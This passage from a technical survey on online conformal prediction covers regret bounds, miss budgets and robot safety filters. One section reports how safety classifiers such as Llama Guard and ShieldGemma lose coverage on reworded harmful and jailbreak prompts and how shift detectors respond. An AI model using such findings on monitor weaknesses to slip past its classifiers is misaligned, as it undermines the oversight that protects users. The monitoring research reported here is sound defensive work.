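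The guarantee in this experiment is about the grader's ratings. If the grader fails on a new kind of text, the algorithm has the same problem as a filter that checks its predictions against a learned target.

Some deployed monitors have neither labels nor a grader. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% without any error signal, and that operators may find out only after days or weeks. Leong tried to repair coverage without new labels by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new prompts. This adapts the weighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues, which depends on an accurate estimate of the shift.

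The estimate failed for three of the four classifiers. Each prompt was represented by several hundred or several thousand numbers, enough for a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones perfectly. All the old examples then got the same minimal weight, which is equivalent to no adaptation. For Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, coverage of reworded harmful prompts was 17.5% without weighting and 19% with it, against a target of 90%. For the one classifier where the weights worked, coverage rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

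Compressing the representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on a collection of real jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test on the other kinds of shift or measure how large the prediction sets became. The method also has no coverage guarantee, because its calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful. The correct labels therefore changed along with the wording, and reweighting the calibration examples cannot correct for that in general.

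Detecting a change was easier. A monitor that compared recent classifier scores with earlier ones raised a correct alarm in 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, after about 40 prompts on average with its shorter window. An operator could use such an alarm to decide when to start paying for labels. But the monitor responds to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. When Leong fed one classifier a mixture of ordinary conversation, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

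## 2026: what tight long-run coverage costs

The online methods described so far correct the miss rate after every round, whether or not the environment has changed. On stable data, this can do harm because the methods also adjust to chance runs of misses and covers. In 2026, statisticians measured this harm and worked out how much of it is unavoidable for any method with a tight long-run guarantee.

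### Averaging the gaps

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, argue that the long-run miss rate is an inadequate target, because rounds with too much coverage cancel rounds with too little. Their example is a random rule that ignores the data and issues the empty set with probability $\alpha$ and the set of all outcomes otherwise.

Their alternative measures the gap in every round before averaging. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the set at round $t$ misses, given all the earlier data and any random choices the algorithm has made. The training-conditional regret over $T$ rounds is

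$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,|p_t - \alpha| .$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the random rule has a gap of 0.9 in a tenth of rounds and 0.1 in the rest. The average gap is 0.18, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is 1,800. A method with small regret also has good long-run coverage, because its expected miss rate is within $\text{Regret}_T/T$ of $\alpha$, but a method with good long-run coverage can still have large regret, as the random rule does.

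Unlike the 2021 bound, a guarantee on $p_t$ needs assumptions about the data. Liang and colleagues assume that the data points are independent and that the score function was trained on separate data. The distribution may still change in ways the algorithm does not know about. It can jump $N$ times or drift gradually by a total amount $K$. $K$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change, across all thresholds, in the probability that a score falls below the threshold.

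### Recalibrating only after an alarm

Their algorithm, DriftOCP, holds its threshold constant for long stretches. It divides the run into blocks of 3, 9, 27, 81 rounds and so on, and takes each block's threshold from the scores in the block before. After every round, it examines all the stretches that began within the current block and end at the present round. For a stretch of $n$ rounds with $m$ misses, it computes

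$$\frac{|m-\alpha n|}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

If this exceeds a set limit for any stretch, the algorithm declares a shift and restarts with a block of three rounds. It checks every starting point because a drifting distribution can cause too few misses and then too many, and the two would cancel in a count taken only from the start of the block.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$ with $N$ jumps, or $\sqrt{T}+K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ with gradual drift. Liang and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sets its thresholds from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, two jumps in 10,000 rounds give a regret of 173, or an average gap of 1.7 percentage points.

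But the theorem's constants are large. For a block that starts at round $\tau$, the alarm limit is $24\sqrt{\log(4\tau)}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, even missing every round could not reach that limit in the first 17,000 rounds, so until then the algorithm would adapt only when a new block began. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues used a limit of 4, which 20 misses in a row exceed.

Those experiments simulated 10,000 rounds of a regression problem under four conditions: noise that jumped twice, a steadily growing bias, steadily growing noise, and no change. They compared DriftOCP with the threshold update, run with three fixed step sizes and two shrinking ones. The best step size differed between conditions, and a user could not have known it beforehand. DriftOCP did about as well in each condition as the best of the five.

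A second version, DriftOCP-full, lets the prediction model keep learning during the run. Its guarantee requires a stable learning method, meaning that replacing one of $m$ training examples changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by $m$.

Neither version guarantees long-run coverage on arbitrary data. The independence assumption also excludes data from a robot whose next state depends on its current one, and Liang and colleagues leave such data to future work.

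### Why a perfect rule breaks a tight limit

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, ask whether one algorithm can have small regret on stable data and still guarantee long-run coverage on any data. They express the long-run guarantee as a limit that must hold for every $T$:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \kappa T^{-\beta}.$$

The number of misses must stay within $\kappa T^{1-\beta}$ of its target, $\alpha T$. The exponent $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and larger values make the limit tighter. At $\beta = 1$, as in the 2021 bound, the count can never be off by more than the constant $\kappa$, however long the run.

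A perfect rule knows the distribution and misses with probability exactly $\alpha$ in every round. Its misses are independent, so their number after $T$ rounds has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)T}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 30 misses after 10,000 rounds and 300 after a million. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.05$, the threshold update always keeps the count within 21 misses of its target. The perfect rule would eventually exceed that limit, so any algorithm that stays within it must sometimes issue a different set from the perfect rule's.

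Over $T$ rounds, the constrained algorithm must disagree with the perfect rule a number of times proportional to $T^\beta$. Suppose the limit allows a deviation of $w$ misses. Over $n$ rounds, chance moves the perfect rule's count by about $\sqrt{n}$ misses, ignoring constants. Once $n$ is a few times $w^2$, this movement exceeds the limit, so the algorithm must disagree with the perfect rule in about $w$ of those rounds. A run of $T$ rounds contains about $T/w^2$ blocks of this length, so there are about $T/w$ disagreements in total, which is $T^\beta/\kappa$ when $w = \kappa T^{1-\beta}$.

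This cost applies even to an algorithm that knows the distribution. One that does not must also learn the right threshold, which adds a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Gui and colleagues prove that the larger cost determines the lowest achievable rate,

$$T^{\max\{1/2,\ \beta\}} .$$

They count the rounds in which the outcome falls in exactly one of the two sets, the algorithm's or the perfect rule's. The expected count against the closest perfect rule equals the sum of the coverage gaps, so it is the same quantity as the regret that Liang and colleagues use.

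The rate changes abruptly at $\beta = 1/2$, which Gui and colleagues call a phase transition. For smaller $\beta$, the limit is wider than the usual fluctuations, and enforcing it does not change the rate. For larger $\beta$, enforcing the limit has the largest effect on the rate.

### Intervening only at the limit

An algorithm that achieves the optimal rate is simple to state. Let $E_{t-1}$ be the number of misses so far minus its target. Then

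$$C_t = \begin{cases} \text{all outcomes} & \text{if } E_{t-1}+1-\alpha > \kappa t^{1-\beta},\\ \text{the empty set} & \text{if } E_{t-1}-\alpha < -\kappa t^{1-\beta},\\ \text{the split conformal set} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm forces a cover when a miss would break the upper limit, and forces a miss when a cover would break the lower limit. In other rounds, it uses ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on every past score. When $\beta$ is below 1/2, the expected number of forced rounds on stable data stays bounded however long the run lasts.

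Adaptive conformal inference can meet the same limits with steps proportional to $t^{\beta-1}$, but its regret is higher. Its threshold moves after every round and fluctuates around the correct quantile by about the square root of the step size. These errors add up to a regret of order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$. The table compares the rates after a million rounds, with all constants set to 1.

| $\beta$ | Deviation allowed | Lowest possible regret | Regret of ACI |
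|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16,000 misses | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 misses | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.7 | 63 misses | 16,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 (constant steps) | 1 miss | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Gui and colleagues checked the rates in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds each, with independent data and $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.3$, the forced rounds added almost nothing to the regret of split conformal prediction. At $\beta = 0.7$, the added regret grew roughly like $T^{0.7}$, as predicted. Under equal guarantees, ACI accumulated regret faster at all three values of $\beta$ they tried, even though it started at the correct threshold.

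With constant steps, the regret of ACI grows in proportion to $T$, so the average gap never shrinks on stable data. The last row of the table shows that every other method with a $\beta = 1$ guarantee has the same problem. The size of the gap still depends on the method. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold update at $\alpha = 0.1$ settles into a random movement with a standard deviation of

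$$\sqrt{\lambda\alpha(1-\alpha)/2} .$$

This is 0.047 at $\lambda = 0.05$, so the true miss probability typically lies between 5% and 15%, and the average gap is nearly four percentage points. By a rough calculation, once the rule that intervenes only at the limit had learned the quantile, its average gap would be about 0.2 points with the same allowance of 21 misses. Most of the instability in this example therefore comes from the update rule rather than the guarantee.

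The constant movement is useful when the data shift. Suppose a robot has taken 9,000 steps with good brakes and its miss count is on target. Its brakes then wear, making every error larger than any before. With $\beta = \kappa = 0.5$, the intervening rule would miss about 53 times in a row before reaching its limit. It would then issue the set of all outcomes on about nine steps in ten and miss on the tenth, just like the rule that ignores the data. This would continue until the new scores made up a tenth of the history, after about 1,000 steps. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while still enforcing the limit.

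They also analyse different limits above and below the target, which suits safety applications, where only an excess of misses is dangerous. If the number of excess misses must never exceed a constant but the number of misses may fall short of the target by any amount, the lowest possible regret returns to order $\sqrt{T}$. At $\beta = 1$, the lowest possible regret is linear only when the algorithm must also avoid too few misses.

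### Budgets that no run may exceed

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a stricter one-sided limit, with no allowance at all. If $M_t$ is the number of misses up to round $t$, the algorithm must satisfy

$$M_t \le \lfloor \alpha t \rfloor \quad\text{for every } t \text{ and every data stream.}$$

One motivating case is a factory inspector who prepares tools for a list of possible faults. Each fault missing from the list needs an immediate correction, and the budget covers one more correction for every ten parts. The inspector must stay within budget throughout the year, so a good year-end average is not enough. The 2021 update can exceed this budget because its bound allows some misses beyond the target.

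At $\alpha = 0.1$, no misses are allowed before round 10. A prediction set that leaves out any possible outcome would miss on some data stream, so each of the first nine sets must contain every possible outcome.

Liu measures the cost of the budget by the size of the sets. The comparison is a rule that knows the distribution and always issues the smallest sets with miss probability $\alpha$, without any budget. In Liu's main example, the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the best 90% interval has length 0.8775. For a method that knows the distribution, the expected extra length over $T$ rounds at $\alpha = 0.1$ is

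$$1.2\;\mathbb{E}[\alpha T - M_T] \;+\; \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\alpha)^2 .$$

The first term penalizes making fewer misses than the budget allowed. The second penalizes changing the miss probability from round to round, which lengthens the intervals on average.

The lowest achievable cost depends on when the user evaluates it.

| Cost evaluated | Order of the lowest cost | Liu's algorithm |
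|---|---|---|
| At one final round, known in advance | $\log T$ | Counting |
| At the round where the expected cost is highest | $T^{1/3}$ | Barrier |
| At the costliest round of each run, found in hindsight | $\sqrt{T}$ | Barrier |

Counting starts with every sequence of covers and misses that stays within the budget throughout and uses all of it by round $T$. It sets the next miss probability to the share of the remaining sequences that continue with a miss. Using every allowed miss keeps the final cost low, but the cost is much higher earlier in the run. Liu proves that any method with a final cost of order $\log T$ must have an expected cost of at least order $\sqrt{T/\log T}$ at some earlier round.

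Barrier does not require the run's end time in advance. It keeps the number of unused misses between zero and a ceiling $L$. A high ceiling can add a penalty of up to about $L$ from unused misses, while a low ceiling requires frequent changes in the miss probability, which add a total penalty of about $T/L^2$. The two penalties are equal when $L$ is about $T^{1/3}$. The total length can be high at some point in a run even when its expected value is low, and this chance variation causes the larger $\sqrt{T}$ penalty in hindsight.

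These rates assume independent data from one distribution, a full set of finite size, and an interval length that curves with the miss probability as in the example. If outcomes are uniform, the length falls linearly as the miss probability rises. The extra length then never reaches 1, because no method is more efficient than issuing the empty set whenever the budget grows and the full set otherwise.

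### The cost in simulations

Liu compared Barrier with a simple guard, which uses the correct 90% threshold and switches to the full set whenever another miss would break the budget. Over 262,144 rounds, the highest expected extra length was 43.9 for Barrier and 159.6 for the guard. Both are tiny compared with a total length of about 230,000, but the full set is only 14% longer than the best interval in this example, so switching to it adds little length. When measured at the round with the most extra length in each run, which is known only in hindsight, the guard did slightly better, at 159.6 against Barrier's 174.7.

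Barrier has a better growth rate than adaptive conformal inference, but it did worse over 16,380 rounds. Its worst-case expected cost was 18.9, compared with 10.2 for adaptive conformal inference with the same guard and a step size tuned for that length. The lowest possible worst-case expected cost was about 5.7.

Liu also predicted California house prices with two models, ridge regression and an ensemble of decision trees. Liu ran each model 160 times, with 5,160 predictions per run and the data in random order. The lengths below are fractions of the full range.

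| Method | Final miss rate | Largest excess over budget | Length, ridge | Length, trees | Full sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 10.0% | 12 misses | 0.354 | 0.280 | 0.02% |
| ACI with guard | 9.8% | 0 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 1.7% |
| Barrier | 9.8% | 0 | 0.360 | 0.286 | 0.5% |

Without the guard, ACI exceeded the budget at some point in every run, although its final miss rate was almost exactly 10%. The guard prevented this and lengthened the intervals by 2.9% for ridge regression and 4.1% for the trees. Barrier needed fewer full sets because it started widening its intervals before the budget ran out.

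### What a miss budget would mean for a safety filter

None of these papers studies robots, so the consequences for a safety filter are an inference. A filter such as ACoFi hands control to the backup policy when the prediction set contains everything. With a hard budget at $\alpha = 0.1$, the backup policy would be in control for the first nine steps of every run, and again whenever the budget ran out.

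Liu's results give a rough idea of how often that would be. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the rate used for ACoFi's simulated car, they imply that the simple guard would need about 840 full sets in 262,144 rounds. The number grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so a run of 600 steps would need about 40. In ACoFi's experiment, the car's backup policy drove for only 22 to 26 steps per run. The estimate assumes independent misses at exactly the target rate, which a moving car would not produce, but it shows that full sets make up a larger share of shorter runs.

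The guard reacts to the number of past misses, so these handovers could happen by chance as well as in real danger. For example, a chance run of small errors could make the guard stop the task policy on an open road. A handover also takes the robot into states where the network may be less accurate, as in the CarGoal experiment, and none of the rates above accounts for that effect.

The empty set is worse, because the filter would then accept any action so that the miss count returns to its target. Two-sided limits are therefore unsuitable for a filter. Counting and Barrier, as published, are also unsuitable because they sometimes issue empty sets, whereas the simple guard never forces a miss.

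Even a hard budget allows misses to cluster because, as Liu points out, it does not control coverage in moving windows. After 1,000 steps without a miss at $\alpha = 0.1$, the budget would allow slightly more than 100 misses in a row.
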